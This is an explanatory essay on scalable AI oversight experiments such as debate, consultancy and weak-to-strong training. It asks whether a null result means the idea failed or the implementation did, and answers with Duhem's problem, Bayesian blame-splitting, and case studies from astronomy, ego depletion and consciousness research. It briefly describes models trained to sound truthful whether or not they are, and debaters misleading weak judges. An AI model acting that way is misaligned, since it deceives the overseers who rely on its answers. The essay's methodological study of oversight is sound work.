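# Telling a Failed Idea from a Failed Implementation in AI Oversight Experiments

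## What does it mean for an oversight method to fail a test?

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people, or weaker AI models, supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. One of the best known is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge. In 2026 Elasky and Nakasako tried it on coding problems and visual puzzles. In 11 of 16 comparisons, judges who read a debate were less accurate than judges who read statements from systems that never responded to each other. Judges who saw only the proposed answers, without any arguments, did about as well or better.

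Perhaps arguing doesn't help a weak judge find the truth, or perhaps it does, but nobody had trained the debaters and judges in this experiment for the job. Elasky and Nakasako allow for both explanations. On their pessimistic reading, judges are too credulous, and more arguments give them more chances to be misled. Their plans for further work include training both the debaters and the judge.

### Why supervision gets harder

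Developers train today's models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce outputs that earn high ratings. This works as long as the raters can recognise a good output, even if they couldn't produce one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give the example of a robot doing a backflip, which a person can't demonstrate but can easily judge.

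Some tasks are beyond even that. A rater may miss a subtle flaw in an answer, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that RLHF then trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are. Waiting to see how things turn out is rarely an option. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considers the choice between two designs for a city's transit system, where each new data point on long-term results would arrive after a ten-year delay.

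### The methods and what researchers compare them with

In the basic debate game of Irving and colleagues, two agents see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards winning. In their example, a traveller asks where to go on holiday, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller hears only this one line of attack and reply, which stands in for the whole tree of possible arguments about the two places.

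Testing whether the second debater helps requires a comparison without one. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy for this purpose. In consultancy, the traveller hears only from Alice, and a coin toss decides whether she argues for the better or the worse destination. The traveller can question her, but there is no rival to challenge her. The researchers designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the only adviser knows more than the rater and can't be trusted. In a second baseline, direct answering, the traveller picks a destination without help.

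The choice of baseline can decide whether a method "fails". In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate with consultancy and direct answering on nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It also beat direct answering in hidden-evidence settings, where only the debaters can see source material. In visible-evidence settings, where the judge sees whatever the debaters see, its advantage over direct answering was small or absent. Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and Nakasako let their consultants choose what to argue for, which may partly explain why debate looks worse in their data.

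Decomposition, also called factored cognition, splits a hard task into small parts that workers can do or check without seeing the whole. For the transit system, one worker estimates construction costs, another works out which routes each design would serve badly, and someone then weighs the answers. Christiano and colleagues turn this into a training method in which a person breaks a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to give the combined answer in one step, so the next round starts with a slightly better model.

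In weak-to-strong training, the subject of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a weaker model labels a set of examples, some of them incorrectly, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The weaker model is like a parent with rusty school French correcting the homework of a nearly bilingual child. Some corrections are wrong, but they may still show the child what the exercise asks for, and the child can then rely on their own French to do it. Researchers usually score the method by how much of the performance gap it closes between a lower baseline and the same strong model trained on correct answers.

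### Sandwiching

These methods are all meant for cases where nobody can check the answer, which makes them hard to test. Researchers usually deal with this by sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) first tried out. The experimenter picks a task on which the model is more capable than an ordinary person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts then use the oversight method to try to get reliable work out of the model, without expert help. Experts are involved only at the end, when they score the result. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, and clinicians then check how well they did.

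Most experiments simplify this. Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with test questions whose answers were already known, and their oversight method was to let people chat with an unreliable AI assistant. People with the assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36. These figures leave out one of the five participants on each task. That person had scored 84% unaided on the exam questions, against 57% for the other four, and so wasn't the non-expert the design needs. The exclusion seems reasonable to me given the design, though it leaves only four people per task.

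Irving and colleagues had suggested another shortcut, which was to give the debaters information that the judge lacks, so that extra knowledge stands in for better reasoning. Hidden-evidence experiments all rely on this substitution. The fuller design is still in use, for example in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), where the non-experts direct an AI system that writes software they can't reliably check.

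### What the theories promise

The case for debate rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if so, both agents do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They support this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of which problems are solvable with limited time or memory. In the analogy, the human judge is replaced by a fast algorithm $H$, whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question $q$. $H$ outputs 1 for "true" and 0 for "false".

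- With no agents, the judge computes $H(q)$ alone. This covers the class P, the problems that a fast algorithm can solve.
- With one agent, the answer is yes if some statement $x$ exists that passes the check: $\exists x\; H(q,x)=1$. This is NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to verify.
- With two agents and one turn each, Alice needs a statement that survives every reply Bob could make: $\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$.

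Each further turn adds another quantifier. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation runs. By the theorem, if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, every problem in PSPACE has a fast judge under which optimal play gives the right answer.

Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can settle a hard question. Alice states how many primes there are below some large number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until a single number is left, which takes about 30 rounds for a range of a billion numbers. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that last number is prime. But Bob has to know in every round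 which half is wrong, so he more or less needs the true counts himself. The same is true of the $\forall y$ in the formula, which ranges over all possible replies. If Bob overlooks the one good reply, a false answer gets through.

So the theorem is about ideal players. Irving and colleagues say that no practical system can play optimally, and they call their hope that nearly optimal play is also honest "far from a solid argument". *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later relaxed some of the theorem's demands with protocols in which the honest side can win with limited computing time. But Kenton and colleagues note that the guarantees apply only once training against the judge's verdicts has converged. Their own experiment, like most, prompted existing models to debate and did no such training.

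Decomposition also has an ideal form. In Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the reader imagines having 15 minutes to answer a question, with help from 100 assistants who are exact copies of the reader. Each assistant also has 15 minutes but returns an answer instantly. If each assistant has 100 assistants too, the two layers contain 10,100 helpers, and the tree can keep growing. Beth Barnes, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), describes the same tree as one model of a good answer, namely what a person would say if they could ask copies of themselves subquestions and the copies could do the same. The two proposals have the same power in complexity terms, since polynomially deep recursion also gives PSPACE.

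The tree requires questions that can be split into pieces a short-lived worker can handle, and workers as capable and motivated as the original. Christiano and colleagues require less in any single round, since coordinated copies of the model need only do somewhat better than one copy, however inefficiently. Their training method learned five algorithmic tasks almost as quickly as training on the correct answers did. One task was to apply a shuffling rule $\sigma$ many times, which is easy to split because $\sigma^{2k}(x)=\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))$. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the result doesn't show whether people can break up real problems, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

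The guarantee for weak-to-strong training is also conditional. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. It also finds that the quality of the weak teacher limits the method, and that a student trained too long can learn the teacher's mistakes.

### Idea failure and implementation failure

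In an idea failure, the method would not work even if carried out as its theory requires. In an implementation failure, the researchers did not carry it out that way, so the idea went untested. A null result, in which researchers don't detect the benefit they expected, can come from either failure or from a study too small to detect a real benefit.

An idea can also fall between these two cases if it works only under conditions that nobody can provide. Irving and colleagues come close to describing such a case. Their theorem implies that above some level of judging ability, debate is limited mainly by the debaters, but they say it is an open question whether humans reach that level. They list possible remedies if people fall short, including majority votes, better instructions and practice. If none of these were enough, debate with human judges would be useless even though the theorem was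 true.

Someone deciding whether to rely on debate next year should treat that case like an idea failure, but someone planning a research programme shouldn't, because what nobody can supply today may be routine in three years. I suspect much of the disagreement over null results is about this. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael grants that models "aren't really that great at judging and debating" and expects that debate will need the kind of investment that RLHF has already had. A critic could agree with all of that and still doubt that the investment would make debate work.

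### From the idea to the score

At least seven steps separate an idea from a number in a results table, and a failure at any of them can produce the same flat score.

| Link | What has to hold | How it can break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory | With ideal players, the method favours true answers | Some lies have no refutation that the judge can follow |
| Protocol | The experiment's rules match those in the theory | Irving and colleagues let agents choose their answers; many experiments assign them |
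| Players | Debaters or workers find the moves that matter | In 46% of judges' errors in human debates, Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence |
| Judge | The judge can tell a sound argument from a plausible one | With both debaters wrong, one of Elasky and Nakasako's judges was right 11% of the time, against 62% under consultancy |
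| Task | The judge needs help, and the method has room to give it | Both of Elasky and Nakasako's stronger debaters solved the coding problem in 82% of rounds |
| Metric | The score counts right answers as right | 171 of the 1,140 coding tasks in the original benchmark had broken tests |
| Sample | There are enough questions and judges to detect a realistic gain | With 128 questions, a score of 75% is uncertain by about 7.5 points either way |

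The metric link is easy to overlook. Elasky and Nakasako repaired the broken tests and ambiguous task descriptions before their main experiment, and the repair alone raised judges' accuracy by 20 to 25 points. That is more than most oversight methods have ever gained over a baseline.​

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) followed up this null result in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using different models and harder tasks. They found that adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of debater and judge. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. They report that the judge's own ability did not predict which pairings would benefit. Yet in June, after adding mathematics problems, the same three wrote in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) that debate helps when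 the judge is above a threshold of capability. The two accounts may be compatible, but they emphasize different conditions. The gains also lend little support to the theory in its original form, because a single critique gave most of the benefit and removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. The theorem relies on a long exchange of attack and reply to let a weak judge decide questions it could not decide alone.

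## Why does a failed experiment not say which part failed?

Elasky and Nakasako had two explanations for their null result, and their data fitted both. Physicists ran into the same difficulty in the nineteenth century. According to *Holism a century ago* (Brenner, 1990), the French physicist Pierre Duhem first wrote in 1894 that an experiment can never refute a single hypothesis, only a whole group of them.

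### Duhem's argument

Duhem's *Physical Theory and Experiment* describes a dispute about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. Franz Neumann held that it vibrates parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, a beam meeting its own reflection from a glass plate should form alternate dark and light bands. He ran the experiment, found no bands and declared Neumann wrong.

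But Wiener had derived his prediction about the bands from Neumann's hypothesis by also assuming that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the light's brightness, and that a photographic plate darkens in step with brightness. Henri Poincaré pointed out that a physicist who measured brightness by potential energy instead could keep Neumann's hypothesis without contradicting the experiment.

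Write $H$ for the hypothesis, $A$ for the auxiliary assumptions (everything else that must hold for the prediction to follow) and $E$ for the predicted effect. With $\land$ for "and", $\lor$ for "or" and $\neg$ for "not", the argument runs:

$$(H \land A) \rightarrow E$$
$$\neg E$$
$$\therefore\; \neg(H \land A), \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad \neg H \lor \neg A$$

Inferring $\neg H$ from this also requires the premise $A$, which the experiment didn't supply. As Duhem puts it, the physicist's conclusion is only as good as their confidence in all the other propositions.

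Testing two theories against each other doesn't show which part of the losing theory failed either. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the opposite. Léon Foucault found that light is slower in water. Duhem disagreed with the many people who thought this settled the matter. He argued that the experiment had decided between two whole systems of optics, and that physicists could probably have built a particle theory that agreed with the result if they had wanted to. An experiment that compares debate with consultancy also compares two whole packages of idea and implementation, so a win for consultancy means something different when the consultants choose their own side than when they are assigned one.

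Duhem thought physicists were like a doctor, who can't dissect the patient and has to work from symptoms of the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel. Oversight researchers are somewhat better off because they can test some parts of an experiment separately, for example by counting how often a debater spots a planted error with no judge present.

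### Quine's stronger version

Duhem meant his argument for physics, but the philosopher Quine extended it to all knowledge in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). On his view, people's beliefs are tested against experience "only as a corporate body" that includes mathematics and logic. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, but sees none when they walk down it, would normally give up the belief. But they could also keep it by supposing that they were hallucinating. Quine concludes that a person can hold any statement true "come what may" by changing their other beliefs drastically enough, and that no statement is safe from revision.

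The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that this confuses what people *can* do with what they can reasonably do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* grants him much of this, but adds that for Quine the principles of good reasoning are themselves beliefs in the same web, so Laudan can't simply appeal to them as a neutral standard. An argument about debate experiments doesn't need to settle this dispute, because nobody has proposed to save debate by revising logic, and Duhem's version is enough to raise the problem.

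Quine is more useful for explaining why two people revise different beliefs. He says that calling a belief central means little more than that its holder is unlikely to give it up when something goes wrong. For a researcher who has spent years on the theory of debate, the idea is central and the choice of judge model is a detail. For a sceptic it may be the other way round. Each can then revise the belief they hold less firmly without making a logical mistake.

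A researcher can also protect an idea by defining it so that no result counts against it. Duhem discusses Édouard Le Roy's claim that no experiment could contradict the law that freely falling bodies accelerate uniformly, because a body that did otherwise would not count as falling freely. Someone could similarly say that a debate which didn't help the judge wasn't a proper debate. Duhem agrees that a physicist who sees an uneven fall should usually blame air resistance, but only because mechanics already accounts for a vast number of facts and corrections of this kind have often worked. Debate has no comparable record. Even a principle with a long record can be abandoned. For centuries, the principle that light travels in straight lines practically defined what a straight line was, but physicists gave it up when they tired of explaining away diffraction.

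A good track record also doesn't settle where the fault lies in a new case. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune. They tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but it didn't exist. Duhem left such decisions to the "good sense" of scientists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes these two cases as evidence that good sense offers little help. That seems right, since the astronomers had as much good sense when they looked for Vulcan as when they looked for Neptune.

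### What a debate experiment takes for granted

Suppose $H$ is that debate helps a weak judge find the truth, and $E$ is that judges in a particular experiment score higher with debates than without. A typical experiment needs at least these auxiliary assumptions to get from one to the other:

- The honest debater can find the flaw in the wrong answer. Knowing the right answer isn't enough, because the judge needs to see what is wrong with the other one.
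- The debater on the wrong side argues competently. A feeble consultant fools nobody, so a judge who hears only that consultant has little need of an opponent.
- The judge attends to the arguments. A judge model that settles on its own first guess, or always sides with whoever spoke last, would score the same whatever the debaters said.
- The answer key is right.
- There is room to improve. A judge who scores 95% alone can gain at most five points.
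- The conditions differ only in the thing under test, so that judges in the baseline don't get more time, more text or clearer instructions.
- The sample is large enough.

Counting the idea itself, there are eight propositions, which gives 256 combinations of true and false. If the prediction followed strictly from all eight together, a null result would rule out only the combination in which all eight are true. The idea is true in 127 of the remaining 255.

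A false assumption doesn't always produce a null result, either. If the debater defending the wrong answer argues badly, judges who read the debate may easily beat judges who answer alone, and debate looks better than it is. Errors in the answer key usually shrink a gain without removing it. When judges choose between two answers and the key is wrong on a random share $w$ of the questions, a true gain of $g$ shows up as $g(1-2w)$. About 15% of the tests in Elasky and Nakasako's original benchmark were broken. If all of those had swapped the right and wrong answers, a true gain of 10 points would have looked like 7.

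An experiment can also give a null result when several assumptions each hold fairly well. For example, a judge working alone might answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. In a debate, the honest debater might expose the flaw in 60% of the 30 questions the judge would have missed, and the judge might follow the point in 70% of those cases. That would correct 12 or 13 answers. If misleading arguments also led the judge to miss 7 questions they would otherwise have got right, the net gain would be 5 or 6 points. With 100 questions, chance alone can shift the difference by about 9 points either way, so this experiment would usually fail to detect the gain.

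### Dividing the blame with probabilities

Real experiments are noisy, so $H$ and $A$ together make $E$ likely but not certain, and the strict argument above no longer holds. The researcher can instead use Bayes' theorem, assigning a prior probability to each combination of $H$ and $A$ being true or false and multiplying it by the chance of a null result under that combination.

In 1979, Jon Dorling used an example from astronomy to calculate how much a failed prediction should lower confidence in a theory and in an assumption used to test it. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) simplified the calculation. The moon was slowly speeding up, and Pierre-Simon Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory explained this. John Couch Adams then found a mistake in the mathematics, and the corrected prediction no longer matched the observations. Astronomers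 kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption, which had seemed plausible, that tidal friction and similar effects were too small to matter. Dorling gave the theory a prior probability of 0.9 and the assumption 0.6. After the mismatch, the theory's probability was about 0.897 and the assumption's was 0.003.

Newton's theory lost little probability because nearly all serious rival theories had the same trouble with the moon. Dorling allowed 2% of the rivals' total probability to theories that would have produced such an effect. He shows that the high starting probability of Newton's theory matters much less than it seems to. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56, while the assumption drops to 0.067.

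A similar calculation for debate might start with a 0.6 probability that the idea is sound and an independent 0.4 probability that the implementation is adequate, meaning that all the auxiliary assumptions hold. The chance of a null result is 0.2 if both are true and 0.95 otherwise. These figures are conventional for a study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

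| Idea | Implementation | Prior | Chance of a null | Prior × chance | After one null |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | Adequate | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.048 | 0.06 |
| Sound | Inadequate | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.342 | 0.44 |
| Unsound | Adequate | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.152 | 0.20 |
| Unsound | Inadequate | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.228 | 0.30 |

The products add up to 0.77, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The probability that the idea is sound falls from 0.60 to about 0.51, and the probability that the implementation was adequate falls from 0.40 to about 0.26. So a null result is weak evidence against the idea.

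A null result would still count against debate more than the failed prediction counted against Newton's theory, because the rival hypothesis, that debate doesn't help, predicts a null very well. With Dorling's priors of 0.9 and 0.6 and the chances in the table, the odds on the idea would fall from 9 to 1 to about 4.7 to 1, while Newton's fell only to 8.7 to 1. Dorling draws the same contrast with the social sciences. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall, but they rose, as most rival theories had predicted, so blaming an auxiliary assumption couldn't save his theory.

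A positive result would have been far more informative, because a method normally needs every part to work in order to succeed but can fail through any one of them. The chance of a positive result is 0.8 if the idea is sound and the implementation adequate, and 0.05 otherwise. A single positive result therefore raises the probability that the idea is sound from 0.60 to 0.91, and the probability that the implementation is adequate from 0.40 to 0.87. The 0.91 depends on false positives being rare, which they aren't if the debaters on the wrong side argue badly.

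### Why repeating the experiment teaches so little

Suppose the researchers run the same unchecked set-up five times and get five nulls. The chance of this is $0.2^5$, or about 0.0003, if the idea is sound and the implementation adequate, and $0.95^5$, or about 0.77, in each of the other three cases. The probability that the idea is sound ends up near 0.47, hardly lower than after one null.

More runs would make almost no difference. Each null all but removes the first row of the table and multiplies the other three by the same number, so their proportions never change. With independent priors, the probability of the idea can't fall below

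$$\frac{P(H)\,(1-P(A))}{1-P(H)\,P(A)} = \frac{0.36}{0.76} \approx 0.474$$

This is the probability of the idea for someone who has learned only that $H$ and $A$ aren't both true. Michael Strevens based his 2001 treatment of auxiliary hypotheses on it, and Gershman (2019) draws on that work and Dorling's to study why beliefs resist disconfirmation. Repeating the experiment can rule out bad luck, but bad luck accounted for only 6% of the probability after the first null result. The main explanations were an unsound idea and a poor implementation, and repetition can't distinguish between them because both predict the same result every time.

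Five null results from different set-ups are stronger evidence against an idea than five from the same set-up. If five teams each built their own version, and each version independently had a 0.4 chance of being adequate, the probability that the idea is right would fall to about 0.18, because it is unlikely that all five versions were inadequate. Actual experiments fall between repeats of one set-up and fully independent tests. Most debate experiments prompted existing models without training them to debate, so if that is a weakness, those experiments share it.

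Checking the implementation helps more than running it again. Suppose a check raises the probability that the implementation is adequate from 0.4 to 0.9 before the result comes in. One null result then lowers the probability that the idea is right from 0.60 to about 0.30, and a second lowers it to 0.17. A single null result from the checked set-up lowers that probability more than any number of null results from the unchecked one.

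### Who decides the numbers?

A researcher who assumed that adequacy was 0.9 without checking would also arrive at 0.30. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, makes this kind of objection to Dorling. In her view, he has done a homework problem by finding probabilities that reproduce a verdict scientists had already reached. If the numbers for theory and assumption were swapped, Newton's theory would be to blame under the same theorem. Answering Duhem's question of which part failed therefore still requires knowing which probabilities are right.

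Mayo also distinguishes having grounds to think an auxiliary assumption is false from lacking grounds to rule that out. She thinks Dorling's figure of 0.003 describes the first situation, when the astronomers were only in the second. The debate example has the same problem. The probability that the implementation was adequate fell from 0.40 to 0.26 although nobody had examined it, so a researcher who then said it had probably failed would only be repeating a prior belief with a small adjustment.

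Dorling's defence is that the exact numbers don't matter if the verdict is stable across all the plausible ones. The verdict was stable in the moon example, but it isn't in the debate example. If the idea starts at a probability of 0.6, a single null lowers it to 0.58 for someone who puts adequacy at 0.1, and to 0.30 for someone who puts it at 0.9. Further nulls can even widen a disagreement between people who both update correctly on the same data. A proponent who starts with the idea at 0.9 and adequacy at 0.2 will keep the idea at about 0.88 however many nulls the same set-up produces. A critic who starts with the idea at 0.3 and adequacy at 0.9 will lower it to 0.11 after the first null and approach 0.04 after many.

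So Mayo is right that Bayes' theorem can't determine where the blame lies. It does show that the two of them should investigate adequacy, because the figure for adequacy accounts for most of the critic's shift in belief. There is more agreement on this than the dispute over Bayes suggests. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, Mayo argues that scientists often solve such problems by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) defends a similar approach from the Popperian tradition. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020) survey the proposed solutions in *Duhem's problem revisited* and conclude that all of them work by adding information about the system under test.

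The calculation is also weak because it assumes that the soundness of the idea and the adequacy of the implementation are independent. A sound idea may be easier to implement adequately because it tolerates flaws in the implementation. If the chance of adequacy is 0.6 for a sound idea and 0.1 for an unsound one, the overall chance is still 0.4, but one null result now lowers the probability that the idea is sound to 0.44. Or debate may be sound only in a form that requires very skilled debaters. If the chance of adequacy is then 0.2 for a sound idea and 0.7 for an unsound one, a null result leaves the probability that the idea is sound at 0.56.

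The auxiliary assumptions may also depend on one another. Five independent assumptions, each 83% likely, have a joint probability of about 0.4. But a stronger model might be better at finding flaws, arguing the wrong side and following an argument, all at once. If the five assumptions were either all true or all false, the probability of an adequate implementation would be 0.83, and the same single null result would lower the probability that the idea is correct from 0.60 to 0.34, instead of to 0.51.

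## When is it fair to blame the implementation?

When Uranus and Mercury strayed from their predicted orbits, astronomers blamed an unseen planet each time. They were right about Uranus and wrong about Mercury, but the two excuses looked equally good when they made them. Nobody knows yet whether an excuse is true when it is made, so we have to judge its fairness another way. Popper, Lakatos and Mayo each asked, in different ways, whether anyone would find out if the excuse were false.

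### Neptune, Vulcan and the philosophers' tests

Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that he condemned saving a refuted theory with an ad hoc assumption, one added only to explain away the failure. He accepted added assumptions that made the theory easier to refute, such as the existence of Neptune. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course, and Johann Galle found it within a degree of that spot on his first night of looking. If Galle had found no planet there, Newton's theory would have been in more trouble than before.

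Le Verrier then tried the same approach with Mercury. The point where its orbit comes closest to the Sun moves by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and in 1859 he suggested that a small planet inside Mercury's orbit, which came to be called Vulcan, was responsible. A country doctor soon reported that he had seen it cross the Sun. Other observers searched for decades without confirming it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the shift with general relativity, without a planet. Popper's rule rightly allows Vulcan as readily as Neptune. Le Verrier's defence of Newton's theory was fair but wrong, and astronomers could discover the error because he had told them where to look.

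Imre Lakatos thought Popper gave up on theories too quickly. In his account, scientists work within a research programme, which has a hard core of claims they refuse to give up and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions they change when a prediction fails. Every programme has failures it can't explain, so he judged a programme by its whole series of changes. A programme is progressive if its new versions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if they predict nothing new or their predictions keep failing. His standard example of degeneration was Marxism, whose defenders explained each failed prediction after the event.

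Researchers can also solve one problem after another and still make no progress on their original question, if their own earlier attempts created all the problems. Lakatos accused the philosopher Rudolf Carnap of this. Carnap had set out to show how facts support scientific theories, and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. The same would be true of research on debate if each paper improved on the last one's protocol while judges still did no better with debate than alone.

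Lakatos later accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's amendment that a known fact can count as a new prediction if nobody designed the theory to explain it, as with Mercury's orbit and general relativity. By the same reasoning, someone who blames weak debaters for one null result deserves credit if that weakness also explains an older null result they didn't have in mind.

For Mayo, a result supports a claim only if the test was severe, meaning it would probably have come out differently if the claim were false. Galle's search was a severe test because, without a planet there, he would be very unlikely to have found an uncharted object so close to the predicted place. The doctor's sighting was not severe, since a small dark dot on the Sun may be a sunspot. An excuse for a null result also has to pass a severe test, and the null result itself can't serve as that test.

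### Ego depletion

Psychologists have tested a defence of this kind. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource, so that people who have just exerted self-control do worse on the next task that requires it. They called this ego depletion. In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall that their meta-analysis of published studies had found an effect of $d = 0.62$, where $d$ is the difference between the group averages in standard deviations. Another meta-analysis found signs that small studies had inflated the effect, and its corrected estimate was close to zero.

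In 2016 Hagger, Chatzisarantis and 23 laboratories published a joint replication with 2,141 participants. According to *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* (Drummond and Philipp, 2017), participants did an easy or a difficult task with the letter "e", then a task that measured their reaction times when some of the information conflicted. The effect was 0.04.

Defenders of the theory blamed the letter task. According to Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, the depleted group in the original version followed more complex rules, had to override a newly formed habit of crossing out every "e", and worked from text that was hard to read. The replication kept only the complex rules. Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs also objected to the task. Discover's *The end of ego depletion theory* granted that researchers had used the replication's version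 less than earlier ones, but doubted that Baumeister and Vohs would have questioned it if the result had been positive.

Even so, it was a fair defence, because Dang had named a fault that other researchers could fix. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) then let the theory's supporters influence the choice of tasks. For *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, they asked experts on depletion to propose tasks, and the participating laboratories rated how well each would work. Each laboratory then used one of two procedures. In the first, everyone crossed out every "e" on one page, which built the habit that Dang had found missing, and half of them then got harder rules for the next page. The researchers then timed how long people persisted with tracing puzzles, most of which were impossible. In the second, people wrote a story, half of them without using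 any word that contained an A or an N. They then estimated quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

Across 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants, the effect was 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if the effect was around 0.30, which is roughly midway between the estimates from the old meta-analysis and the 2016 study.

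Vohs and colleagues also asked people how hard the first task was. The depleted group reported much more effort ($d = 1.64$), so the tasks demanded more of them. The difference in reported effort was far larger for the writing task (3.09) than for the letter task (0.46), but the writing task had a smaller effect on later performance (0.01 against 0.12). The comparison is imperfect because the two procedures measured later performance differently, but it doesn't support the idea that harder first tasks would have revealed the effect.

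Englert and Bertrams (2021) argued in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* that this study didn't settle the question either. The study's data also offer some support for a new defence of the idea, which is that the tasks were perhaps hard without being tiring enough. The groups differed much less in reported fatigue than in effort, and an exploratory analysis found a larger effect among people who said they were more tired. Someone could test that too, but Vohs and colleagues report an effect of only 0.10 in another multi-laboratory study that Dang has since led.

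The defence now supports a much smaller claim than it did in 2016. An experiment needs about 80 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.62, and about 8,700 to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.06. If depletion exists but its effect is only 0.06, the usual small laboratory study had almost no chance of detecting it.

### Agreeing on the verdict in advance

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories design an experiment together and commit beforehand to what each result would mean. The Cogitate Consortium did this for two theories of consciousness and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself and is located mainly towards the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, consciousness arises when the brain broadcasts information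 widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, plays a central role.

In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues describe how supporters of the two theories agreed on and registered their predictions, the criteria for passing or failing, and the interpretation of each outcome. The two sides also weighted the predictions, partly by how central each was to its theory. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. They showed faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes to 256 people for between half a second and one and a half seconds, and recorded brain activity with scanners or, in 34 patients, with electrodes in the brain. They used a third of the data to refine their analysis and the rest to test the predictions.

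| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where does activity reveal what a person sees? | At the back of the brain, both the kind of picture and the direction it faced, as predicted | In prefrontal cortex, the kind of picture but mostly not its direction; the agreed criteria required both |
| Does activity follow the picture's duration? | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back stayed active while the picture was visible, as predicted | None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted bursts at both its start and its end |
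| Do the relevant areas synchronise? | Only briefly and at low frequencies, instead of throughout at high ones | Not on the agreed measure, though an exploratory measure fitted the prediction |

Proponents of integrated information theory thought the results supported its overall claim. They accepted that the prediction about synchrony had failed, but suspected that the measurements were at fault. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that the prediction concerned, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex. They also objected that the analysis included electrodes that the agreed rules excluded. Both objections are specific, and the proponents pointed to a follow-up study with denser recordings in monkeys that could test them.

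The theorists also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted, which is a weaker defence. Ferrante and colleagues did find synchrony there, but it lasted less than 0.75 seconds, and the brain's immediate response to the picture explained most of it. Having both excuses also protects the theory from either result of a follow-up with denser recordings. If the follow-up finds high-frequency synchrony, the theorists can blame the original electrodes, and if it doesn't, they can blame the predicted frequency. For it to be a real test, they would have to choose one excuse beforehand.

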